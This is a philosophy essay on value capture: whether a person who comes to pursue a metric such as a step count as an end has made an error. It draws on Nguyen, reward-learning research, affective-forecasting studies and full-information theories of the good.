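On each ordinary day, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a trip becomes possible and she can start training for it the next day. After a day of training, she can either go to the hills or train again. After a day in the hills, she returns to ordinary life.

Her best policy is to train for a day whenever she gets the chance and then go. On average, a full cycle takes 100 ordinary days, one day of training and one day in the hills. It brings her 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. In general, if the day in the hills is worth *M* and the daily chance of a trip is *ε*, the average is

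*ε*(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2*ε*)

Now suppose Ana comes to enjoy training for its own sake, so that a day of it is worth 1. If she still goes to the hills, each cycle is worth 21, or about 0.21 a day. If she keeps training and never goes, she gets 1 a day.

| Ana's policy | Average per day by her original aims | Average per day by her new aims |
|---|---|---|
| Never train or go | 0 | 0 |
| Train for a day, then go to the hills | 0.19 | 0.21 |
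| Train for ever | −1 | 1 |

By her new aims, training for ever is the best thing she can do. By her original aims, it is the worst.

A much smaller change would have been enough to stop her going to the hills. If a day of training is worth *x*, going to the hills gives her (*x* + 20)/102 a day and training for ever gives her *x*, so she stops going once *x* is above about 0.198, or about 1% of what a day in the hills is worth to her. If *x* were 0.1, she would still go, and the change would leave her no worse off by her original aims.

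Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward from its value, which includes the rewards the state leads to. Training has a low reward, but it has a high value because it leads to the hills. They say a reward function conflates the two if it is a weighted mixture of them. With Ana's figures, a mixture with just over 6% of the weight on value would make her train for ever. They prove that for any minimum weight on value, however low, every mixture that meets it leads to the worst outcome in their model if the end is good enough and chances to reach it are rare enough.

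The danger arises when an end is rare and the means to it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function derived from human feedback. To finish the level, the program had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned function rewarded it for being on the way to the key.

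They trace the mistake to how people choose. If Alice orders vegetables instead of ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider what each option leads to, then in an idealised case with unlimited data, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. Before Ana's aims changed, she chose to train before every trip, and someone applying this method to those choices would conclude that she loved training.

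When a program's designer makes this mistake, it is a factual error, because the designer still has the original aim. But Ana's own aims have changed, and if she no longer cares about the hills, the −1 in the table is her score by a standard she no longer holds.

### Judging the change by her earlier aims

A defender of the internal standard can appeal to what Ana valued when she bought her step counter, when she still wanted health. Let V₀ be her terminal utility function at that time. The consequences of buying the counter include its effects on what she later wants and does. If not buying it would have been better by V₀, then buying it was an error. The error was factual if she had no idea that the counter would change her, and instrumental if she could see that it would defeat her purpose and bought it anyway.

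A purchase that leads to value capture can still pass this test. Nguyen points out that people often buy trackers because they expect a score to motivate them. Suppose Ana would never have kept up mixed training and, without the counter, would have stayed on the sofa. Walking too much is still better for her health than staying on the sofa, so by V₀ she should buy the counter even if she knows it will make her want steps for their own sake.

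When the test does find an error, the error is in a decision Ana made a year ago, which is not enough for a critic who thinks she is failing now. Ana might agree that buying the counter was a mistake by the aims she had then, just as a convert might agree that by his old beliefs he should never have gone into the church. But that would make her walk today a mistake only if her earlier aims had authority over her present ones.

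It is hard to see why Ana's earlier aims should take priority over her present ones. The internal standard was appealing because it kept others from overruling her in the name of aims she doesn't share, and she no longer shares the aims she had when she bought the counter. Nor do we usually think that a person's earlier aims come first. If Ana wanted a horse above all else when she was eight, she hasn't failed as an adult by not owning one. A critic could instead judge her by the aims she had the year before she bought the counter, but he would need a reason to choose that year. If his reason is that her values were better then, he is relying on an external standard.

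The test is also biased against change. Let V₁ be her utility function after the change, let *a*₀ be the available action with the highest expected V₀, and let *a*₁ be the one with the highest expected V₁. Then by definition

V₀(*a*₁) ≤ V₀(*a*₀) and V₁(*a*₀) ≤ V₁(*a*₁)

So whatever Ana comes to want, what she now does can never serve her earlier aims better than the best she could have done for them. Judged by those aims, a change of ends can't be an improvement, and by the same reasoning it can't be a loss when judged by her later aims. The counter that got Ana off the sofa is an exception only because she would not have acted on her old aims as well as the formula assumes.

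This bias makes it hard to tell a loss from an enrichment. Suppose Ana's sister takes up running for her health and comes to love it. She now runs on winter mornings when swimming would do her more good, and she would keep running even if it did nothing for her health. Nguyen's experience of climbing was similar. He told himself that it was making him fitter, but in retrospect what he loved was how it felt to move well. Most people would say that both had gained, but judged by health alone, Ana's sister has lost something, and so has Nguyen if another sport would have made him fitter.

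One way to save the test is to include everything else the sister wanted before she started running. She presumably wanted to enjoy her life, and running has given her a new way to do that. So her change may pass when judged by V₀ as a whole, while Ana's fails, if Ana's knees hurt and she hardly sees her friends. This fits Mill's reason for approving of acquired desires, and it gives the expected verdict on both sisters.

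The standard works less well for people who originally wanted the wrong things. A lawyer who cared about little except getting rich might take on a few poor clients to improve his firm's reputation and come to care about justice for its own sake. If he then gives up most of his income, the change is bad by his earlier aims, even if he and everyone who knows him think it was the best thing that ever happened to him. The standard can also be too lenient. If Ana's delight in her daily total outweighs the pain in her knees, her earlier wish to enjoy life may count in favour of her capture.

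Another way to save the test is to ask whether the new aim has joined the old one or displaced it. In the hill-walking example, Ana can enjoy training at 0.1 a day and still go to the hills, but at 0.2 she never goes. A person who notices that she is growing fond of a means could take the example as a warning, especially if the means is always available and the end is not. But displacement is a loss only if the old aim still matters, and Ana in version C would dispute that it does.

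The fact that an aim began as a means to some purpose does not by itself give that purpose authority over it, so a critic can't settle the question by citing the aim's history alone. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists explain the apparently inborn desires for food and play by their indirect links to genetic fitness. Yet nobody thinks a child's love of play has failed her if it doesn't help her to have descendants. The comparison supports only this general point, because evolution isn't a person with aims, whereas Ana did once want to be healthy.

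Some people have no earlier aims to consult. Nguyen's definition covers people who adopt a metric as a shortcut, before they have worked out what they want. A prospective law student may start to care about the rankings before she has ever asked herself what she wants from a legal education. At most, she had a vague aim, and it is unclear whether her choice of school could fail to serve it.

### Nguyen's account of the harm

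Nguyen can explain what this student has lost because his account doesn't depend on her earlier aims. He traces the harm of pursuing a proxy to people no longer adjusting their values to fit their own lives, while Neth traces it to the features the proxy leaves out.

Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that we learn what to value by trying out specific goals and noticing what it is like to live by them. A goal probably suits us if we feel interested and happy, and probably doesn't if we feel bored and listless. Nguyen began climbing with the usual goal of completing harder and harder routes, which climbers grade by difficulty. Eventually he got stuck and came to dread his climbing days. So he started looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with as much control as possible, and he came home from his trips feeling restored.

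Ana can't adjust her step counter in this way, because she has no say in what it counts. Nguyen argues that large institutions have a good reason to use rigid metrics, because people in distant offices need to compare and add up the figures without knowing the local details. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easier for a government to administer, but ten acres might or might not support a family. Replacing a bad metric with a better one therefore wouldn't solve Nguyen's problem, because the new one would have to be rigid too.

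Nguyen describes his argument as instrumental and is undecided about whether control over one's values is good in itself. He claims that people know their own personalities and circumstances better than an institution does, so the values they adjust for themselves will do more to help them flourish. He accepts that a rigid target is sometimes worth adopting despite its drawbacks, for example when huge numbers of people have to cut carbon emissions together.

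An instrumental argument depends on what the person wants. If Ana wants an absorbing and satisfying life, then living by a step count that she never adjusts is probably a poor means to it, and the internal standard supports Nguyen's criticism. Most people may be in this position. But if Ana doesn't want such a life, or no longer does, his argument relies on an external benchmark. Nguyen says that value capture interferes with our flourishing even when we are fully informed and consent to it. The internal standard can't support that claim about someone who has given up her other aims and knows what she is doing.

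Ana can tell for herself that she is bored, but her boredom is evidence against her values only if a boring life is worse for her. A nurse on a quiet night shift may be bored for hours and still think that she is doing exactly what she should. Value capture also needn't be boring. Nguyen himself remarks that people who live for money can be energetic and wholehearted. Such a person passes the plainer test of whether a life is engaged or listless. To show that he is missing something, Nguyen would have to say that his life isn't *rich* enough, and he may not care about that kind of richness.

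In his lecture *Value Collapse*, Nguyen also argues that values direct attention, so very clear values can make people closed-minded about what else might matter. The internal standard can accept part of this. If Ana thinks only about steps, she may overlook the first signs of damage to her knees, a factual error that matters to her if she still dislikes pain. She may also never discover that she would have loved swimming. This is a different kind of loss, because it doesn't set back any of her present aims. Good's theorem doesn't help here either, because it assumes that her aims stay fixed.

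### Ends that a person can put down

*The Score* keeps the three-part definition of value capture and adds a name, the Gap, for the distance between what a system measures and "what actually matters". Nguyen illustrates it with Twitter. One reader might chuckle at a post and another might have his life changed by it, but if both click "like", the site counts them equally. A post that changes someone's mind over a week may get no like. Nguyen had joined to talk to people and learn from them, so when he began searching his thoughts for anything that might go viral, he was failing by his original aims. But a user who joined to become famous might find no gap between the count and what matters to her. If something else "actually matters" for her anyway, the benchmark comes from outside her own aims.

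The book also describes a harmless way of treating a proxy as an end. In what Nguyen calls striving play, a person temporarily tries to win because she wants the experience of trying. Charades is no fun unless the players really want their teammates to guess the phrase. But if they lose and everyone has laughed a lot, most of them go home happy. They could stop wanting to win when the game ended.

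This suggests that we also ask whether Ana can put down a goal she has taken up. Suppose she enters a month-long step contest with her colleagues and cares intensely about coming first. If she goes back to swimming when the month is over, she was able to put the goal down, and we can judge the contest by whether she enjoyed it and how it affected her health. If she can't stop, her aims may have changed in a more lasting way.

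People may not always be able to set such goals aside so easily. Henderson, in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, doubts that games are as separate from ordinary life as Nguyen suggests. He recalls a card game meant to cheer up a friend whose mother had just died. The whole point of the game was to be offensive, but when he played a card about dead parents, as the rules allowed, he hurt his friend. Ana's contest could also affect her ordinary life if she lets down a friend to win it.

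Outside games, scores are harder to walk away from. Henderson reports that Nguyen considers building better metrics, or abandoning metrics along with the institutions that need them, but prefers what he calls value federalism. People would use standardised metrics for the large projects that require them and set their other values themselves or in small groups. Ana could then follow a national campaign's vaccination target and still decide for herself what fitness means.

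It may be hard to use metrics while keeping one's own values in a competitive profession. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a set of reading notes on the book, contrasts a compromiser, who uses the language of metrics to get things done but keeps her own values, with someone whose values have come to match the metrics completely. The second person may score higher because she has no other values to protect. If that earns her a promotion, she may give the metrics even more weight when she judges her colleagues. She has succeeded by her own aims, but colleagues who still care about other things will find those things harder to pursue.

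## Can people be mistaken about their own ends?

In version C, Ana says she wants steps for their own sake, but people are sometimes wrong about what they want. A lawyer may work for years to become a partner in her firm, succeed, and conclude that she never really wanted it. If Ana is wrong in the same way, she has a false belief about her own mind. Her mind is part of the world, so this can count as a factual error under the internal standard.

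To fit this into the loss formula, let *V* be Ana's terminal utility function, as before, and let *W* be what she believes it to be. Call an action *mistaken* if it has the highest expected *W* under the accurate probabilities *q*. If she is right about everything except her own aims, and acts sensibly, she loses

V(*best*) − V(*mistaken*)

Suppose walking is worth 4 to her and mixed training 9, but she thinks she cares mainly about steps, so *W* gives walking 10 and mixed training 6. She knows exactly what walking does to her knees, but she walks anyway and loses 5, as in versions A and B. A doctor can't help her this time, because she has no medical facts wrong.

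The formula makes sense here only if there is a fact about *V* that is separate from what Ana believes about it and from what she does. For some aims, there may be no such fact.

### Spelling out a vague end

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, does not deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in an essay of the early 1960s called "Deliberation Is of Ends". In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's Greek phrase covers what an end consists of as well as what brings it about. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, usually starts with a very vague idea of one and has to work out what would count as interesting for her before she can look for flights.

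Henry Richardson built a theory on this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) and called the process specification. Bernard Williams had also allowed for it, and his examples of practical deliberation include deciding what would make for an entertaining evening.

Ana's step count might be a specification of this kind. Perhaps she wanted to be healthy, had no clear idea what that meant, and settled on 10,000 steps a day as her version of it. She may never have thought that walking would *cause* her to be healthy. In that case, she has no false belief about causes, and because the count isn't a means, she hasn't chosen an inadequate one.

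She may still have made a factual error if a more definite aim lay behind the vague word. Suppose she had always wanted, without putting it into words, to stay active into old age without pain. When her knees start to hurt, she says, "This isn't what I meant." She was wrong about what her aim consisted of, and *V* already existed when she made the mistake. Someone who asks an estate agent for a "quiet" flat can make a similar mistake. If trains have always kept them awake and birdsong never has, they already have a definite aim, and they have described it badly if the agent shows them a flat above a railway line.

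But Ana might say the same words without having had a definite aim. One way to tell is to check whether her answers were settled before anyone questioned her. If she would object to painful knees however the subject came up, she probably had an aim that the step count left out. If her answer would depend on whether someone first mentioned her knees or her pride in a long streak, she is probably making up her mind as she goes. In that case, she had no definite aim for her specification to misrepresent.

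A vague aim can still rule some things out. Suppose Ana wants to be healthy but has never decided whether that means endurance, freedom from pain or a long life. If mixed training is better than walking for all three, walking is the worse way to pursue her aim. If walking is better for endurance but worse for the other two, her aim doesn't settle which she should do. So a choice counts as an error under this standard if it is a mistake on every precise reading of the aim, but the standard doesn't determine whether a choice is an error when the readings disagree.

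On Richardson's account, an aim can be made more specific only if anything that satisfies the specific version also satisfies the original. "To be healthy enough to walk in the hills at seventy" passes this test, but "to walk 10,000 steps a day" fails because a person can do that on ruined knees. So when Ana adopts the step count, she replaces the aim of health instead of specifying it. If she believes the two are the same, she is wrong about what health is. A critic can tell her so without appealing to his own values, provided that she meant by "health" roughly what other people mean. If she only ever used the word to mean keeping her step count up, he has corrected only her vocabulary.

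Many ends are vaguer than health. If Ana wanted to "make something of herself", almost anything could qualify, and so might a step count. Richardson would ask whether her specification of that end fits with her other ends and helps make sense of them. This test uses only Ana's aims, but she can pass it in more than one way. If pursuing the count clashes with seeing her sister, she could restore the fit by walking less or by ceasing to care about her sister, and if she gave up all her other aims for the count, her ends would be very coherent.

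### Wanting what will not satisfy

Psychologists have studied a more familiar mistake, in which people get what they want and are disappointed. Gilbert and Wilson (2000) named this mistake in *Miswanting*. To miswant something is to believe mistakenly that getting it will make you happy (World Wide Words, *Miswanting*).

People can usually predict whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They tend to overestimate both, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the impact bias. A buyer who overestimates the pleasure of owning a new car, for example, might do better to spend the money on something else. Wilson and Gilbert trace the bias partly to focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much we will think about an event after it happens. The buyer pictures herself enjoying the car and forgets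 that she will mostly be thinking about work, dinner and the traffic.

In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published a study of the impact bias outside the laboratory. Their subjects were undergraduates whose university assigned them to houses at random, which matters because students who choose their own housing might differ in other ways that affect their happiness. The students expected to be much happier in some houses than in others. But according to *Happy Money* (2013), a post on a statistics blog, those in the sought-after houses were no happier on average than those in the unpopular ones.

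The students seem to have known what they were overlooking. When researchers asked them what would matter most to their happiness in a house, they named social life, community and their relationships with roommates, as The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported. But just before they learned their assignments, they gave much more weight to each house's physical features. These varied a lot from house to house, while the social features varied less. So the students based their forecasts mainly on the features that distinguished the houses, even though those features made little difference to life there.

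If these students wanted to be happy, their forecasts were ordinary factual errors, like Ana's in version A. Miswanting therefore usually shows that people are mistaken about whether something will serve an end they know they have, rather than about the end itself.

The mistake also did not necessarily harm the students. If the social life was about equally good everywhere, a student allowed to choose might as well have taken the nicer building. The false forecast would hurt her only if she gave something up because of it, for example by paying higher rent or moving away from her friends.

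In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) compared how satisfied home buyers expected to be with their lives in five years with how satisfied they turned out to be. Moving into their own home was associated with higher life satisfaction, but buyers overestimated how much of the gain would last. The revised abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News, limits this finding to people who moved mainly because they were buying a home.

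People with extrinsic life goals accounted for the overestimate. This could mean that they understand themselves poorly. But a buyer who wanted a house partly for the status it would give her may have got what she wanted, even though she was less satisfied with her life than she had predicted.

### Did the forecasters answer the question?

Some of the impact bias may come from how psychologists measure it. In a typical study, they ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. When that time comes, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event. If so, the psychologists are comparing predicted feelings about the event with reports of general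 happiness.

Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy they would feel if Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Predictions were almost the same whether the question was about their feelings in general or about the result. Obama's supporters gave averages of 7.43 and 7.50, and McCain's gave 3.01 and 3.06. After the election, students who reported their general happiness had predicted feelings that were too extreme. McCain's supporters in particular were much less miserable than they had expected. But among students who reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual happiness was 0.89 for this question and 0.30 for the general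 one.

In a second field study, psychology students predicted how they would feel two weeks before an exam and reported their feelings two to seven days after learning their grades. For one group, the researchers first asked how the students would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made it clearer that the general question that followed was about something else. Most students did worse than they had expected. The table gives these students' average happiness, again from 1 to 9.

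| What the researchers asked about | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, usual procedure | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| Feelings in general, after the extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Feelings about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the error from 1.94 points to 0.63, so a misunderstanding seems to explain much of the bias in this study, but not all of it. The students still expected a bad grade to lower their general mood more than it did.

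Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies and found much more overestimation when researchers asked a general question after a delay. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, used a faulty classification, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results.

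The disagreement changes some of the figures substantially. For questions about a specific event, asked immediately afterwards, the original analysis found an average overestimate of about zero. Wilson and Gilbert put it at 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the disputed studies. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) rejected the recoding and pointed out that, with or without it, general questions asked after a delay produced the most overestimation.

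They also ran a new experiment on what should count as "immediately". One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 out of 9. People who read the article and reported their feelings straight away averaged 4.33, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average was 3.41 after a few questions about how well written the article was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. So even a short task before people report their feelings can make a fairly good forecast look bad.

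Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. Whether this error matters to Ana depends on what she wants. Suppose she expects that meeting every target for a year will make her very happy. If she wants a better day-to-day mood, she will probably be disappointed, and her forecast is a factual error. But she might want the pride she would feel whenever she looked back on the year. People make sacrifices for weddings and mountain summits partly for that kind of feeling, which they seem to predict best. A critic cannot say whether she is wrong without knowing which feeling she wants, and she may not have distinguished the two herself.

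### Choosing against one's own happiness

She may also have wanted something other than a feeling. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked 2,699 people to imagine choosing between two options. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours' sleep, while the other pays $140,000 and allows six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Some answered only one question, so the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

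The option people said they would choose matched the one they predicted would give them greater well-being 83% of the time on average. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among Cornell University students, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness, the figures were 23% and 1%. Mismatches were most common in a scenario about careers, where 35% of the students expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the more practical path. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers showed a mismatch.

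The impact bias can't explain these results, because the researchers compared choices with the happiness people expected, whether or not those expectations were accurate. If happiness were the students' only terminal aim, a third of them would have been making an instrumental error about their careers by choosing an option they themselves thought would make them less happy.

More likely, many of them had other aims. The students also said how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Once the researchers had allowed for happiness, the aspects that best predicted the students' choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Happiness was still by far the best single predictor. Across all the scenarios, it accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. In the career scenario,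 though, the share rose from 24% to 37%. A student who takes the practical path to support her parents has considered her own happiness and decided that something else matters more.

When the researchers asked the students whether any such choices had been mistakes, only 7% said yes, although 23% thought they might regret them. People may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and a student can regret a choice that she would still defend. In 28% of cases, respondents said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other, which is a sign of weak will. Excluding these cases did not change the conclusion that other aims helped to explain people's choices.

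The results are limited because the choices were hypothetical. Some of the disagreement may have come from asking the same people both questions, because it was smaller when different people answered each one. The disagreement also depended on the wording. In Denver, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and with predicted happiness 17%.

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, respondents favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness, which could be read as a sign of proxy failure. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues had found similar results earlier and attributed them to "lay rationalism", a tendency to give too little weight to how one will feel and too much to considerations that look like solid reasons, including anything with a number attached. A salary would then be attractive for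 much the same reason as a step count. Benjamin and colleagues suggest instead that money serves other things people care about. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and Benjamin and colleagues take no position on which answers best reveal what people want.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists, rather than the people choosing, have misunderstood. By the internal standard, at least, unhappiness alone doesn't prove an error. If Ana expected the step count to make her happy, her unhappiness counts against it. But if she expected to be less happy and chose it anyway, a critic would have to show that she wasn't pursuing something else. The critic can't just assume that everyone really wants to be happy, since that was Mill's claim and it needs an argument.

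### Learning what one values

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about the theory of rational agents, proposed that people discover their own values by gathering evidence. Someone who says, "I thought I wanted this, but then I tried it and it was pretty dull," is reporting that she was wrong about her values. But no one can work out what to value from facts about the world alone, so it is puzzling where the evidence could come from. In a follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they write that our brains treat felt reward, the signals of pleasure or displeasure that the brain produces in response to experience, as evidence about our values.

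In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that he values it. He then learns that it is ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values it. When someone tells him that the dish is very healthy, he raises his estimate again without feeling anything new, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that his disgust probably comes from a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which he would feel whatever his values were, so he gives it less weight. Lorell compares this with finding a wet pavement. You might think it had rained, but you would be less sure once you noticed that the sprinklers were on.

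If this is right, Ana in version C might be making a factual error after all. She feels a rush of pleasure whenever she reaches her target, and she takes it as a sign that she values steps for their own sake. But the badges and congratulations from her counter could produce the same feeling.

Suppose that she starts out thinking there is an even chance that she values steps in themselves. If she does, there is a 90% chance that reaching the target will please her. If she doesn't, and the counter is silent, the chance is 10%. Bayes's rule then gives

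P(she values steps | pleasure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Suppose instead that the badges would please her 75% of the time even if she didn't value steps. The 0.1 becomes 0.75, and the probability that she values steps falls to about 0.55. Her pleasure is then very weak evidence, and if she is 90% sure that she values steps, she has misread it. These figures are invented, but the mistake is plausible. It would also allow the standard to apply to a person who sincerely reports that her metric is what she cares about.

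However, the proposal may bring in an external benchmark. If Ana's values are whatever makes her brain produce the most reward, then she can be wrong about all the aims she would recognise as her own. *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* quotes a commenter on the original post who imagines a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it, and so avoids it. His restraint would be a failure if we judged it by felt reward. It seems more natural to say that he is acting on his values and resisting the pleasure.

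Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as evidence of a person's values, not as the values themselves. The man who eats escamoles shows that a person can discount this evidence. On this view, the sadist can also discount his pleasure if he has reason to think that something other than his values causes it. Evidence of this kind is not an external benchmark, because it only indicates what a person's values are.

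But a thermometer can be wrong because there is an actual temperature. Lorell acknowledges that the proposal raises the question of what the "real values" are that reward is evidence of. The follow-up post answers that values are fictional in the way that Harry Potter is. We can have beliefs about Harry and learn more about him, but only through words on a page or pictures on a screen. In the same way, we learn about our values through reward signals.

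This comparison allows for some errors. A reader who thinks Harry has a sister is wrong, because the books settle the matter. But they settle it only because there is nothing more to Harry than what his author wrote. If reward signals determine Ana's values in the same way, then she values whatever the best overall reading of those signals implies. Felt reward is then the standard again, although a few misleading moments can be discounted. And if the books leave something out, such as what Harry ate on some ordinary Tuesday, no reader can be mistaken about it. Ana's values might have similar gaps, such as the vague ends she has yet to specify.

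The problem is clearest when someone else controls the signals. Suppose the maker of the counter finds a way to make every thousandth step deeply satisfying. After a year, nearly all of Ana's evidence suggests that she values steps. Either the maker has changed what she values, in which case her belief is true, or it has misled her about values that haven't changed. John and colleagues would presumably give the second description of a drug addict. But to choose between the two, we would need a way to find out what Ana values without relying on the signals.

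Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values can lie in how she divides up the possibilities, as well as in the rewards she assigns to outcomes and the value she expects from actions. If Ana sorts her days into those when she hit the target and those when she missed it, an afternoon's swimming counts as a miss. She might enjoy the swim a great deal and still learn nothing from it about what she values, because she has no category in which it could count as a success.

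Ana could learn more about whether she wants steps for their own sake by switching off the badges for a few months. She could record how she feels on days when she walks and days when she swims, without marking any day as a success or failure. If her pleasure in the count faded along with the badges, she would have good reason to doubt that she ever wanted steps for their own sake. If it lasted, she would have better evidence that she does, and a critic who relied on the internal standard would have to accept her claim.

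## Would full information expose bad ends?

Switching off the badges would teach Ana something about one of her aims. Now suppose she also knew every fact that bore on her life, could picture each one clearly, and made no mistakes in reasoning. If she then stopped caring about steps, we might conclude that her present aim is bad for her, however she feels about it.

On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and John Harsanyi among the philosophers who have developed or endorsed such accounts. Like the internal standard, these accounts start from the person's own desires. But they are meant to support criticism of her ends as well as her means, even though Hume thought reason could never criticise ends.

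### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person first gathers the available information that could affect how much she wants something. She then brings this information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Nobody praises or blames her, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the desire. He calls the desire irrational if it fades, and rational if it survives or if the process creates it.

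Suppose Ana has dreaded swimming pools since she was five, when an older boy held her head under water. She knows that her local pool is safe, so she has no false belief for Hume to criticise. Her dread might fade if she repeatedly pictured the shallow water and the lifeguard. If it did, Brandt would conclude that it was irrational. His test therefore counts some attitudes as irrational that Hume's does not.

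Brandt's test may not be a test of rationality, though. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational desires from irrational ones. If Ana wants to give her sister a kidney, but watches accurate films of the operation every night until she can't go through with it, few people would conclude that her wish to donate was irrational. Brandt could insist that she also picture her sister's recovery, but the films might still affect her more. His test can also be too lenient, since a childhood dread that no information could remove would count as rational.

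Railton's version separates the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates it with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a familiar glass of milk. The test has three steps:

1. Start with Lonnie as he is, including what he wants.
2. Give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and make him perfect at choosing means to his ends. Railton calls the result Lonnie-Plus.
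3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want, if he were about to be in Lonnie's position.

Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The third step is needed because an informed person has different needs. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a leaflet about knees, since she would already know everything in it, but she would want the actual Ana to read it. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, on this account, what is good for someone depends on natural facts and not on anyone's opinion. Ana can therefore be wrong about her own good.

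### When information changes the aim

Learning the facts doesn't change Lonnie's desire to feel better. He resembles Harsanyi's Ron, who wanted the wrong medicine. In both cases, the internal standard replaces *p* with *q* and leaves *V* unchanged. As long as someone's aims stay fixed, information can change only their choice of means.

But vivid information might also change her aims. Let *V*⁺ be the terminal utility function Ana would have after full information, and suppose her options have these expected values under the accurate probabilities:

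| Option | By her present aims (*V*) | By her informed aims (*V*⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed training | 9 | 10 |
| Swimming only | 6 | 12 |

Judged by her present aims, Ana loses nothing if she chooses mixed training and 3 if she only swims. Judged by her informed aims, she loses 2 if she chooses mixed training and nothing if she only swims. Both columns use the same probabilities, so no further fact about knees or swimming pools can show which set of aims measures her good. Someone has to choose which aims to judge her by, and a critic who chooses the informed ones, *V*⁺, no longer holds her terminal aims fixed.

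People can easily mistake a change of means for a change of aim. Sobel describes a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. If he already wants to eat things he enjoys, pineapple is a means to that end, and an accurate *V* should include the pleasure. Similarly, if Ana wants to enjoy her exercise and would love swimming, the value of swimming by her *present* aims should be higher than 6. The two columns differ only if she would come to want swimming for a reason that none of her present aims supports.

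Hubin keeps to the first kind of case, so if a friend asks him how to make money on the stock market, he will tell her which shares to avoid. An adviser who used *V*⁺ might instead tell her that she would care less about money if she knew more about life, which could be good advice but isn't what she asked for.

We can't settle the matter by always favouring the aims a person would have afterwards. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist discusses someone who would prefer to be single if she got married, and married if she stayed single. Whichever she chooses, she will then prefer the other option. Becoming fully informed could also change what a person prefers, and we would need a reason to give the new preferences priority.

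Ana may have her own reason to defer to *V*⁺. According to Sobel, Williams thought that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. If Ana wants to live by informed desires, deferring to *V*⁺ serves one of her present aims. But she can want to know the facts without agreeing to let them change her. A monk may want true beliefs about everything and still refuse a month of luxury that he knows would end his interest in monastic life. Good's theorem gives him no reason to accept, since it assumes that his aims stay fixed.

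### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Velleman argued in 1988 that Brandt's test has no single result, because there are many ways to represent the same facts. Ana could learn what walking does to her knees from a table of injury rates, a film of a worn joint, or a neighbour's story. All three might be accurate and vivid but affect her desires differently.

The best reply is to choose the representation that most accurately conveys what each option would be like for her. If several are equally accurate, we can say that something is good for her only if she would want it under all of them. Some comparisons would then have no answer, but the same was true of Ana's vague ends.

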